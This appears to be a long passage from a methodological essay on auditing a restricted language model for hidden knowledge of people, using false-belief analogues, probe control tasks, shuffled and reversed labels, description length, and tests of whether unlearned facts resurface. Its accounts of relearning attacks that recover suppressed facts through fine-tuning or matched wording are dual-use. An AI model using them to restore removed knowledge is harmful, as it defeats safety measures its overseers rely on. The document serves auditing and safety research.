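Even when two stories have matching events, the wrong answer may be more tempting in one than in the other. In the usual photograph task, one doll replaces another after the picture is taken, so the child chooses between two dolls. In a false-belief task, one box contains the marble and the other is empty. Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks*, suspected that children find it harder to ignore an object when the alternative is nothing. So they photographed an empty screen and put a doll in front of it while the picture developed.

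Of 25 autistic children, 22 passed the standard photograph task, but only 10 passed the modified version, the same number as passed the false-belief task. In a comparison group of 25 children with learning difficulties, 22 passed the standard task, 18 the modified version and 23 the false-belief task. The modified task and the false-belief task may have been hard for the autistic children for different reasons. Nine of them wrongly remembered the doll as being there when the experimenter took the photograph, and Russell and colleagues found no correlation between passing the two tasks. Still, a small change to the scene removed more than half of the autistic children's passes on the photograph task, which would be enough to reverse the result of an audit.

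A language model may be more likely to choose an answer that the story mentions last or most often. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a published set of 192 false-belief and true-belief passages built from 12 templates. Each passage mentions each location twice, and the set varies which location comes first and which comes last. An auditor should use the same controls in both tasks.

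### False signs

A signpost resembles a belief more closely than a photograph does. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes a task in which a sign shows that an ice-cream van is at the playground. The van then moves to the church, and the experimenter asks which location the sign shows. After the move, the sign is wrong because, unlike a photograph, it is meant to show where the van is now.

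According to Leekam's review, typically developing children's scores on false-sign tasks correlate strongly with their scores on false-belief tasks, even after controlling for age and performance on false-photograph tasks. Training on either the sign or the belief task can also improve performance on the other, but training doesn't transfer between the photograph and belief tasks. In *Non-specificity and theory of mind* (Iao and Leekam, 2014), autistic children also did poorly on a sign task that required very little language.

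Bowler, Briskman and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Mind or Predicting Signal-Dependent Action?*, built a task in which a driverless train acts on a false signal. A toy plane lands on a yellow or a blue pad, a light shows the colour of the pad, and the train follows the light to deliver goods to the plane. In the test, the light shows the colour of the empty pad, and the child has to predict where the train will go.

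Bowler and colleagues gave this task and a Sally-Anne test to 67 children, some autistic, some with intellectual disabilities and some typically developing. In every group the two tasks were about equally hard, and mostly the same children passed both. The correlation between the tasks was above 0.55 in each group, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the study by Perner and colleagues, the correlation between the belief and photograph tasks was 0.15.

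The original train story had no event corresponding to Anne's moving the marble, because the experimenter had secretly rewired the light. Bowler and colleagues worried that this made the task easier, so they ran a second experiment with 43 new children, in which a toy bird landed on one pad and set off the light, and the plane had to use the other pad. The correlation remained strong. The tasks still differed in one way. Before the test, the children had to predict the train's route correctly in five out of six practice trials, but they had no such practice with Sally.

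Training transfers between signs and beliefs, which is a reason to give each task its own copy of the restricted model. A copy that had already learned the comparison task might learn the social one faster. The transfer also shows a drawback of matching the tasks closely. The more they have in common, the more of the model's understanding the comparison subtracts, so a general understanding of misleading information would no longer count as knowledge of people.

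### Ana's key as a computer file

The story of Ana's key can become a story about a laptop with an outdated copy of an index, a file that lists where everything on a shared disk is stored.

| Step | Person | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | Ana and her brother each remember where things are in their flat. | A laptop and a desktop each keep a copy of the index of their shared disk. |
| First location | Ana leaves her bicycle key in the kitchen drawer. | The laptop saves a decryption key in the archive folder. |
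| Absence | Ana goes for a run. | The laptop goes offline. |
| Change | Her brother hangs the key on a hook by the door. | The desktop moves the key to the backup folder. |
| Need | Ana comes home and wants to ride her bicycle. | The laptop reconnects and has to open an encrypted file. |
| Question | Where will she look for the key first? | Where will it look for the key first? |
| Answer | The drawer | The archive folder |

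The computer version includes a counterpart to the small step from wanting the bicycle to needing the key. Each version also needs a matching example with the opposite answer, in which Ana is in the kitchen when her brother moves the key, or the laptop is online when the desktop makes the corresponding change. Neither version states that a person or computer misses changes while away, so in both the model has to learn this from the examples.

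Asking which folder the laptop's index lists would probably be too easy. Perner and colleagues printed a shape on a doll's shirt, made a drawing of the doll, and then changed the shape. When they asked 17 young children what was on the doll's shirt in the drawing, 53% were right. In another condition, they printed the original shape on a second doll's shirt instead of making a drawing, and 94% could say what the second doll had on. The second doll had only ever had one shape, so there was nothing to confuse them. The laptop's index likewise contains only one location for the key. Asking where the laptop will look keeps the conflict between the index and the disk, and treats the index, like a signpost, as a guide to where things are now.

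If the restricted model learns both versions in 300 steps, the simplest explanation is that it has learned a rule about records that miss changes, much like the procedure for tracking who was present. Its speed on Ana's story is then no evidence that it knows anything about people. It might still know about them, because it could have picked up the idea of a mistaken belief from novels and applied it to laptops. Bowler and colleagues considered whether children similarly learn to understand minds first and then apply that understanding to the train by analogy. They argued against this because children should then find the train task harder than the Sally-Anne test, and the children didn't. The auditor can test for this in a model by checking whether a never-exposed baseline learns the laptop stories equally fast.

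A model restricted to computing may learn the laptop version more easily for reasons unrelated to people. Its training data probably contains many discussions of folders, lost connections and outdated copies. For example, the model might need 600 steps to learn Ana's version without any knowledge of people, but only 300 with hidden knowledge of them. If its knowledge of computing also lets it learn the laptop version in 300 steps, the auditor will see equal times and wrongly conclude that it has no hidden knowledge of people.

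Expertise could also cause the opposite error. Many real systems update their copies as soon as they reconnect, so the model may expect the laptop to look in the backup folder, and would have to unlearn this first. The comparison would be fairer if the task came from outside the model's expertise, such as the driverless train for a model trained on computing.

### Calibrating difficulty

Writing the stories carefully cannot establish that two tasks are equally hard, because difficulty depends on the learner. Four-year-olds do better on false-belief tasks than on false-photograph tasks, while adults are faster and more accurate on the photograph tasks. *Multisession Anodal tDCS on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Improves Mentalizing Processes* found this adult pattern both in people with many autistic traits and in people with few.

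The auditor therefore has to measure difficulty with learners that resemble the restricted model but are known to lack knowledge of people. These can be much smaller than the restricted model, so the auditor can train a dozen with different sizes and mixtures of data. Some should be trained on the restricted model's own field, so that the auditor can measure how much that expertise helps with the comparison task. The auditor writes more story templates than the test needs, measures how long the small models take to learn each version, and keeps the pairs that take equally long. This is safer than making an easy story harder by adding a third computer, which would change the number of reasoning steps.

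The small models that learn the social version fastest should also tend to learn the comparison version fastest. Equal averages don't guarantee this, as the 28 children who passed only one task show. If different models learn each version fastest, the tasks probably depend on different abilities, and a large restricted model could be unusually good at one of them without knowing anything about people. Calibrating on small models also assumes that the two versions stay matched at the restricted model's size. The auditor can test this by checking whether the gap between the two versions changes as the small models get larger. If some gap remains, the auditor can correct for it with a ratio that combines two models and two tasks.

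A single pair of tasks is weak evidence even after calibration. Some unnoticed mismatch will almost certainly remain, and it is about as likely to favour the social version as the comparison. A restricted model with no knowledge of people would then learn the social version faster about half the time. With eight pairs whose flaws are independent, the chance that it would learn the social version faster in all eight is about 1 in 256.

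Combining several comparison tasks works only if their flaws are independent. *Understanding drawings and beliefs* found that autistic children did as well as typically developing four-year-olds on a task with an outdated drawing, but worse on false beliefs. An outdated drawing is no more false than an outdated photograph, so this result is open to the same objection as the photograph results it seemed to confirm. Eight stories about laptops would have a similar problem, since expertise in computing would help with all of them. Mixing subjects would be better, for example with stories about a train that follows the wrong light, a thermostat with a stuck sensor and a warehouse robot with an old stock list.

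Factual social tasks are harder to pair with a comparison task, because a question about embarrassment or gifts has no sequence of events to copy. The closest equivalent is a set of conventions from another field, such as what wire colours mean in different countries, with the same number of rules and exceptions. The auditor can match the amount of material, but not how well it fits with what the model already knows. Customs about gifts follow partly from what people want, so a model could learn some of them from a general understanding of agents with goals. Wire colours are closer to arbitrary, so a model might learn the customs faster for that reason alone.

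## Tasks with shuffled or reversed labels

The auditor can keep the social stories and change only their answers, rather than write a second set of stories. The two tasks then match exactly in wording, length and number of options, even for questions about embarrassment or gifts, which are hard to pair with a non-social task. In a shuffled-label task, the auditor reassigns the answers at random, so a model can only memorise them. In a reversed-rule task, the answers follow a consistent rule that contradicts how people behave.

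### Random tags for familiar words

To study what a language model has learned, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe may be using grammar that the model already represented, or it may have learned grammar from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell these two cases apart.

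The main task was to choose one of 45 grammatical tags for each word in a text. In the control task, each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always count as a preposition. The random tags were drawn in proportion to their real frequencies. A language model can't have learned these arbitrary assignments from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

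These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with a large hidden layer learned arbitrary tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Kane and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning revealed hidden behaviours best when it could change only a limited share of the parameters.

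Selectivity can also differ between models when accuracy is nearly the same. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and only 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Two models that learn a social task equally fast could likewise be learning it in different ways.

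### What to shuffle

When each story has two possible places, it is best to shuffle between "the first place" and "the last place" and then fill in the names. Otherwise the answer to Ana's story might be a container that doesn't appear in it. The auditor can shuffle in at least three ways:

| Shuffle | New answers | What it removes | What a model can still learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per story | Each story has its own random answer | Any link between a story and its answer | The training stories one by one, and the form of an answer |
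| Per type | All stories about one character have the same random answer | The link between what characters know and where they look | Which answer goes with which character |
| Within groups | Stories that share a template exchange their real answers | The link between a story's details and its answer | How often each answer is right for each template |

If each story's answer is assigned at random, nothing a model memorises will help with new stories, so its accuracy on them should stay at 50%. The auditor can measure only how long the model takes to learn the training stories. If accuracy on new stories rises above 50%, some of them are probably near-copies of training stories, and the real task has the same fault.

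Shuffling labels per type, as Hewitt and Liang did, lets the auditor test the model on new stories about the same characters. The difficulty depends on the number of characters. With 20, the model has only 20 arbitrary answers to memorise, and it may well do this faster than it learns about false beliefs. Hewitt and Liang had this problem with a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Their control randomly assigned each word one of three behaviours, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on this control and 92.3% on the real task.

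Shuffling labels within groups shows how well a model can do using only the most common answer in each group. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this method to study the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They took the model's internal state at each point in this reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some of these states led the second run to the right answer, and the researchers trained a probe to predict which ones would.

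States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating how early a state came. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore ran two controls. One gave every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that each position kept its own success rate. The scores below are averages over 25 reasoning tasks. They give the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5:

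| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Differences in success rate between positions therefore explain very little of the probes' performance. In an audit, it would be natural to shuffle labels within each story template. This would preserve shortcuts based on how often the last container mentioned is the right answer, but break the link between the labels and what the characters know. If a model scored nearly as well on the shuffled version as on the real task, it would have learned little except the shortcuts.

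### Counting effort in bits

Selectivity compares final accuracies, whereas an audit is about speed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that reflects both. They imagined sending the labels to someone who already has the model's internal states and an identical untrained probe:

1. Send a small first block of labels without compression. With *K* possible labels, each one costs log₂ *K* bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
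2. The sender and the receiver each train their probe on all the labels sent so far, in exactly the same way.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label that the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Repeat the last two steps with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits sent. If a probe learns from few examples, the number of bits needed per label falls in the early blocks, and the quality of the probe's final predictions determines how far it can fall. Voita and Titov point out that the description length is related to the area under the learning curve. One advantage for an auditor is that it needs no threshold, although it counts training examples instead of steps.

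They applied it to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but sending the random tags took nearly twice as many bits because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer. Description length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten, while accuracy ranked them wrongly for eight.

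A single total can still mislead. Suppose three models learn from 1,000 two-answer questions. Each one guesses at first, which costs 1 bit per question, and then suddenly learns the task:

| Model | Questions before it learns | Probability it then gives the right answer | Total bits | Excess bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 90% | 237 | 85 |
| B | 500 | 90% | 576 | 424 |
| C | 100 | 70% | 563 | 49 |

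Models B and C have almost the same total, but B learned slowly, while C learned quickly without becoming very good. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) separates these cases by splitting the total in two. The first part is what the total would have been if the model had performed at its final level from the start. The second, in the last column, is the excess that built up while the model was learning. Model C's excess is the smallest partly because it had less to learn, so an auditor should report both parts.

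The measure that Donoway and colleagues proposed for telling latent capabilities from absent ones is an excess of this kind:

excess description length = total bits − number of examples × average bits per new example after training

Because the second term uses new examples, memorising the training set doesn't count. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess is zero when every example has its own random label. They also recommend scoring only the words of the answer, so that learning the form of an answer doesn't count as progress on the task.

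### Random labels are easier for some models

Hewitt and Liang's control assumes that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this when they compared three methods on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Two were ordinary probes. The third left the model unchanged and trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the text. They also ran all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters:

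| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix is the least trustworthy method by selectivity, because its accuracy on the trained model falls by only 19.8 points when the tags are random. But it looks best when judged on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, where it did barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn very little by itself. All three methods were also much worse at random tags on this copy than on the trained model, so success on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe.

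Hewitt and Liang's own results also supported this. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second. They attributed the difference to individual words being easier to identify from the first layer. Selectivity is still useful, but it isn't a pure measure of a probe's capacity to memorise.

A model that has read novels probably represents names, families and kitchens in more detail than one that has read only manuals, so it may memorise shuffled answers to stories about people faster. An auditor who uses the shuffled task to measure general learning ability would then count some of the model's knowledge of people as general ability, and underestimate the savings. The auditor can check for this by also having the model memorise shuffled answers to stories about laptops. If it memorises the answers to stories about people faster, it is probably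 more familiar with their content.

Any control also adds random variation. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had trained on benchmark questions, and corrected for superficial differences between the suspect questions and others. When Braun repeated this with different random splits of the data, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance results used to judge significance. Accounting for this raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. An auditor should shuffle the labels several times and include the resulting variation in the margin of error.

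### Memorising is not the same as finding a rule

A more basic limitation is that the shuffled task has no rule to find. A capable model will learn a task with a rule faster than a shuffled one, whether or not it knows anything about people. An ideal learner with no knowledge of people needs about 20 two-answer examples to pick the right rule from a million candidates, but to master 1,000 shuffled stories it has to memorise all 1,000 answers, which takes 50 times as many examples. A large gap between the two tasks is therefore equally consistent with latent knowledge and with skill at finding rules.

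Measuring information instead of accuracy doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes only a single example. Donoway and colleagues describe related experiments in which first teaching a model multiplication in one notation reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. As the training set grew, the information absorbed per example fell steadily when the capability already existed, but rose at first when the model had to learn something new.

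However, the existing capability need not be knowledge of people. Donoway and colleagues argue that so few examples are enough because the model only has to choose among a small set of things it can already do. If a model has learned from software logs to keep track of outdated copies, that set already includes the right rule for Ana's story. The measurements would correctly show that the model had a latent capability, but an auditor could easily mistake it for an understanding of people.

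A shuffled-label task can still rule out that a model passed the social test by memorising it, which is a danger when the stories reuse a few characters and places. If the model learns the real task in 300 steps but has barely begun to learn the same stories with shuffled labels by then, memorisation can't explain its speed.

The auditor also shouldn't assume that shuffled examples have no effect on how much of its knowledge a model shows, since even examples with random labels can prompt it to use what it already knows. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models a few labelled examples in the prompt, a method called in-context learning that leaves the parameters unchanged. Replacing the labels with random ones barely reduced performance, presumably because the examples still showed what kind of task it was. In *In-Context Learning Learns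 Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed the broader conclusion that the labels hardly matter. They measured the probabilities the models gave to the right answers and found that random labels almost always did harm, which increased with the number of examples.

### Reversing the rule

Like the real task, the reversed task has a rule to learn, so general learning ability should help with both. Knowledge of people should help a model learn the true rule but hinder it on the reversed one. A model that learns both rules quickly is probably just a good learner, while one that learns only the true rule quickly probably started with knowledge of how people normally behave.

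In a reversed version of Ana's story, anyone who misses a change looks in the new place, and anyone who sees it looks in the old place. If Ana is out when her brother moves the key, she goes to the hook. If she is in the kitchen and watches him move it, she goes to the drawer. As in the real task, a model has to work out who was present, and each answer is correct in half the stories. A model that always names the key's real location therefore scores 50% on both versions.

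The reversed task also needs the stories in which Ana sees the change. Without them, the reversed answer would always be where the key really is, so a model that tracked only objects would get every answer right from the start.

This reversal also contradicts much more than human psychology, since robots, foxes and laptops with outdated files lack information about changes they missed too. A model that had learned about any of these might be slow to learn the reversed rule, even if it had learned nothing about people. Factual tasks avoid much of this problem. For example, the auditor could write stories in which people bring wrapped presents to funerals and condolence cards to birthdays. A model that had learned only about machines should have little more trouble learning these customs than the usual ones.

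### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have tested language models on simpler reversals by swapping the labels of a familiar task. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, put 16 examples of each label into a prompt and flipped the labels on a growing share of them, so that "negative" might stand for a favourable film review. They graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples should score below 50%.

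OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples had their true labels and 22.5% when every label was flipped, so it followed the flipped rule in 77.5% of cases. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones.

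They also replaced the labels with meaningless words, "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. An auditor could add a third version of the social task, in which the model answers "foo" if the character looks in the old place and "bar" if not. This would show whether a slow start on the reversed rule comes from what the model expects people to do or only from the usual meaning of the answer words.

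Later studies agree that flipped labels are hard to learn from a prompt but disagree on whether small models can do it. Kossen and colleagues found that performance improved with more examples but leveled off before the models fully followed the new rule. However, the same kind of model could learn an entirely new task. Llama 2 learned to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, although the messages can't have been in its training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to follow flipped labels on financial text than to adopt a persona. These tasks differ in difficulty, so neither comparison proves that prior knowledge was the obstacle.

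Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples cannot make models of this size reverse their labels. The paper's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so the reported rate of exactly zero has no bearing on the conclusion. Ordinary accuracy is more informative. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled film reviews and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it was following the flipped labels about half the time. The effect was still growing with each added example, so more examples might have reversed the model's answers.

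*Semantic Anchors* also reports a case where the model's prior knowledge was weak. Without examples, the model scored only 40.6% at judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight correctly labelled examples raised this to 78.4%, and eight with flipped labels raised it to 71.6%. The flipped examples apparently helped the model recognise the task even though every label was wrong. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, learned flipped labels to some extent on tasks that involve understanding a passage.

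All of these experiments used prompts, so they don't show how many steps of fine-tuning a model would need to learn a reversed rule. Fine-tuning can probably overcome almost any prior expectation eventually, so an auditor would need to measure how much longer the reversed rule takes to learn than the original.

### Reversed rules that are hard in themselves

A model may learn a reversed rule slowly simply because the rule is complicated. A never-exposed baseline has no expectations about people to overcome, so the gap between its two learning times shows how much harder the reversed rule is in itself. With invented figures:

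| Model | Steps for the true rule | Steps for the reversed rule | Reversed ÷ true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never-exposed baseline | 600 | 720 | 1.2 |
| Restricted model 1 | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Restricted model 2 | 300 | 900 | 3.0 |

Both restricted models learn the true rule twice as fast as the baseline. Model 1 is also twice as fast on the reversed rule, as expected of a better learner with no knowledge of people. Model 2 is slower than the baseline on the reversed rule, which is much harder to explain without such knowledge. The ratio of 3.0 is good evidence that model 2 had expectations about people. It doesn't measure how much the model knew, because part of the delay is the time needed to unlearn an old answer, as with the invented facts that a model had first learned wrongly.

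The results from text-davinci-002 suggest a more serious problem. The model could clearly recognise a favourable review, but it could still follow the flipped labels most of the time. A capable model can predict what a person would normally do and then choose the other answer, so its knowledge of people would help it with both the normal and the flipped labels. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that it was only a good learner.

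One remedy is to reverse only some of the customs. For example, the auditor could reverse a random 20 of 40 customs and train the model on all 40 together. The model can't just always choose the opposite answer, because it doesn't know in advance which customs are reversed. It should learn the unreversed customs first if it already knows how people behave, and both groups at about the same speed if it knows nothing about people. The auditor can then reverse the other 20 in a second run, so that an unusually easy custom doesn't favour either group. A baseline is still useful, because real customs may fit together better than reversed ones, which would make them easier to learn even for a model that has never read about people.

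## Testing for facts that the new training did not contain

A good learner can pick up almost any rule from examples, but it can't learn an arbitrary fact that the examples leave out. Suppose an auditor trains a model on the birth years of some invented people, and the model also gives the right years for people who were not in the training data. If it does this more often than chance would explain, it had probably stored those years already. This test depends much less on general learning ability than any comparison of learning times does.

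### Taught and untaught facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) developed the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to find out whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They objected to relearning time as a measure because it lacks a reliable baseline.

They define removal with the example of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer (1948), the model's parameters should be just as they would have been had the answer been 1949, apart from random variation. In symbols,

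*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the model's parameters before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) is its parameters afterwards. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that were as independent as possible, meaning that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. They applied unlearning to all the facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning hides all the facts in much the same way, training that uncovers some should uncover the others too.

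Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | When the model learned the answers | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of major events in the 20th century | Original training | At least 88% |
| Exam questions, split by subject | Original training | At least 88% |
| Biology and cybersecurity | Original training | At least 88% |
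| Birth years of invented people | Later fine-tuning | Under 35% for two of the three methods |

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught facts, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 80%, a model that has lost the knowledge has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would produce, while 88% is far above it.

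Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. Its best score on the birthdays left out of the fine-tuning was 31.2%. This is slightly above 25%, but the highest of several scores is usually inflated by luck. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses the same split, reduces this problem by averaging accuracy over neighbouring passes through the data before taking the highest value.

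A small flaw in the questions can change the result. In an earlier version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning recovered the untaught answers. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, fine-tuning no longer recovered most of those answers for two of the unlearning methods.

### Photographs of unusual aeroplanes

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran a similar test on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which gave them an exact baseline for a network that had never seen it. They trained a network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then used various unlearning methods to remove the influence of 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. Accuracy on these 500 fell to about 50%. They then trained the network further on only the other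 photographs.

For several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed photographs rose to nearly 100%. The network retrained without those photographs started at just under 50% and stayed there, despite the same further training. The other photographs therefore didn't contain enough information to classify the removed ones, so the recovery came from something the unlearned networks had kept.

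The result depended on choosing unusual photographs. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical aeroplanes instead, the retrained network classified them all correctly without having seen them. It did nearly as well on aeroplanes chosen at random, most of which were typical. Similarly, if an auditor tests for facts that any capable model could guess, correct answers will not show that the model had latent knowledge of them.

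The baseline also needs the same fine-tuning as the tested model, because fine-tuning may raise its accuracy too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes this in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Even a model retrained without the facts recovered some of them after further training, much as Phi-1.5 did with facts about the fictitious authors that Feng and colleagues used.

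### The form of the sentence

The wording of training sentences can affect whether a stored fact resurfaces. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about 200 fictitious authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then tested what further training would bring back those ten authors' full names. One set of training questions asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they came from. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the forgotten questions.

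The questions with the same wording restored far more of the names. With one unlearning method, they did so after a small number of updates at a point where the questions about the same authors restored none. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

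A model trained without the ten authors never produced any of their names after either kind of training, so the matching sentences must have made stored names easier to produce rather than supplying them. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The author's full name is" more than the names. Training the model on these phrases with other authors restored the phrases, and the model then produced the forgotten names again. When they reworded the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the model lost the names more thoroughly.

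They also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the topic of the training text had appeared to be the main influence. When they trained on each kind of text for the same number of steps and compared the best scores, most of the effect of topic disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much as training on passages about Harry.

An auditor could therefore miss stored facts by wording all the training sentences one way and all the test questions another. Wording could also create a false contrast between subjects if the questions about people resembled the training sentences more closely than the questions about pumps did. The auditor should write each test fact in several forms, some close to the training sentences and some not, and use the same mixture for every subject and model. If the training includes "The usual human body temperature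 is 37°C", a matching test sentence might begin "The usual length of a night's sleep is". A different form might ask when someone who falls asleep at eleven will probably wake up.

The result can also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. Fine-tuning appeared to restore the original accuracy when they looked at which letter the model preferred, but some models showed no such recovery when they compared the probabilities of the written answers. Because the two methods can disagree, an auditor should report both scores.

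### Facts that stay hidden

A model can store a fact and still fail this test. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the second half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

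Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason in the models' internal states. A model that had seen only one version of a biography hadn't linked the person's employer to their name, and could predict the employer only after reading the facts that came before it. Training on five varied versions linked each fact directly to the name. A restricted model that had seen a fact about people in a single leaked document might likewise have stored it in a form that fine-tuning can't easily bring out.

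The study of medical codes by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi included a similar test on a model that had not been through unlearning. They taught it 400 identifiers from a catalogue of gene functions and withheld another 400. Of the withheld identifiers that the model didn't already get right, only 5.8% became correct at any point in training. The model was more likely to have shown latent knowledge of these beforehand, as the logic of the test predicts. But training can also erase knowledge, and the model was more likely to lose identifiers it already knew if they were withheld from training. An auditor should therefore test the untaught facts before training and at several points during it.

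Psychologists have found the same kind of recovery in people. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) describes a study in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and forgot some of them. Relearning part of the layout improved their memory of the rest, though not all relearning studies find this effect. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* offers an explanation based on simple neural networks. In these networks, each association is spread across all the connections, so relearning some associations moves every connection closer to its earlier value.

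Stone and Jupp proved that relearning some associations improves the others if the network forgot them because its connections drifted at random, but makes the others worse on average if the connections all shrank towards zero. Their networks were much simpler than a language model, but the proof shows that accuracy on untaught facts can drop even when a network has stored knowledge of them.

A restricted model may be harder to test than an unlearned one. Unlearning can block access to many facts in the same way, so training on a few of them may restore access to the rest. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if each fact were hidden separately. If knowledge of people leaked into a restricted model by accident, nobody deliberately hid it, so it may just be faint, with no shared block for training to remove. Correct answers to untaught questions would still be good evidence that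 the model had stored the knowledge, but a lack of correct answers would be weak evidence that the knowledge was absent.

### Choosing facts about people

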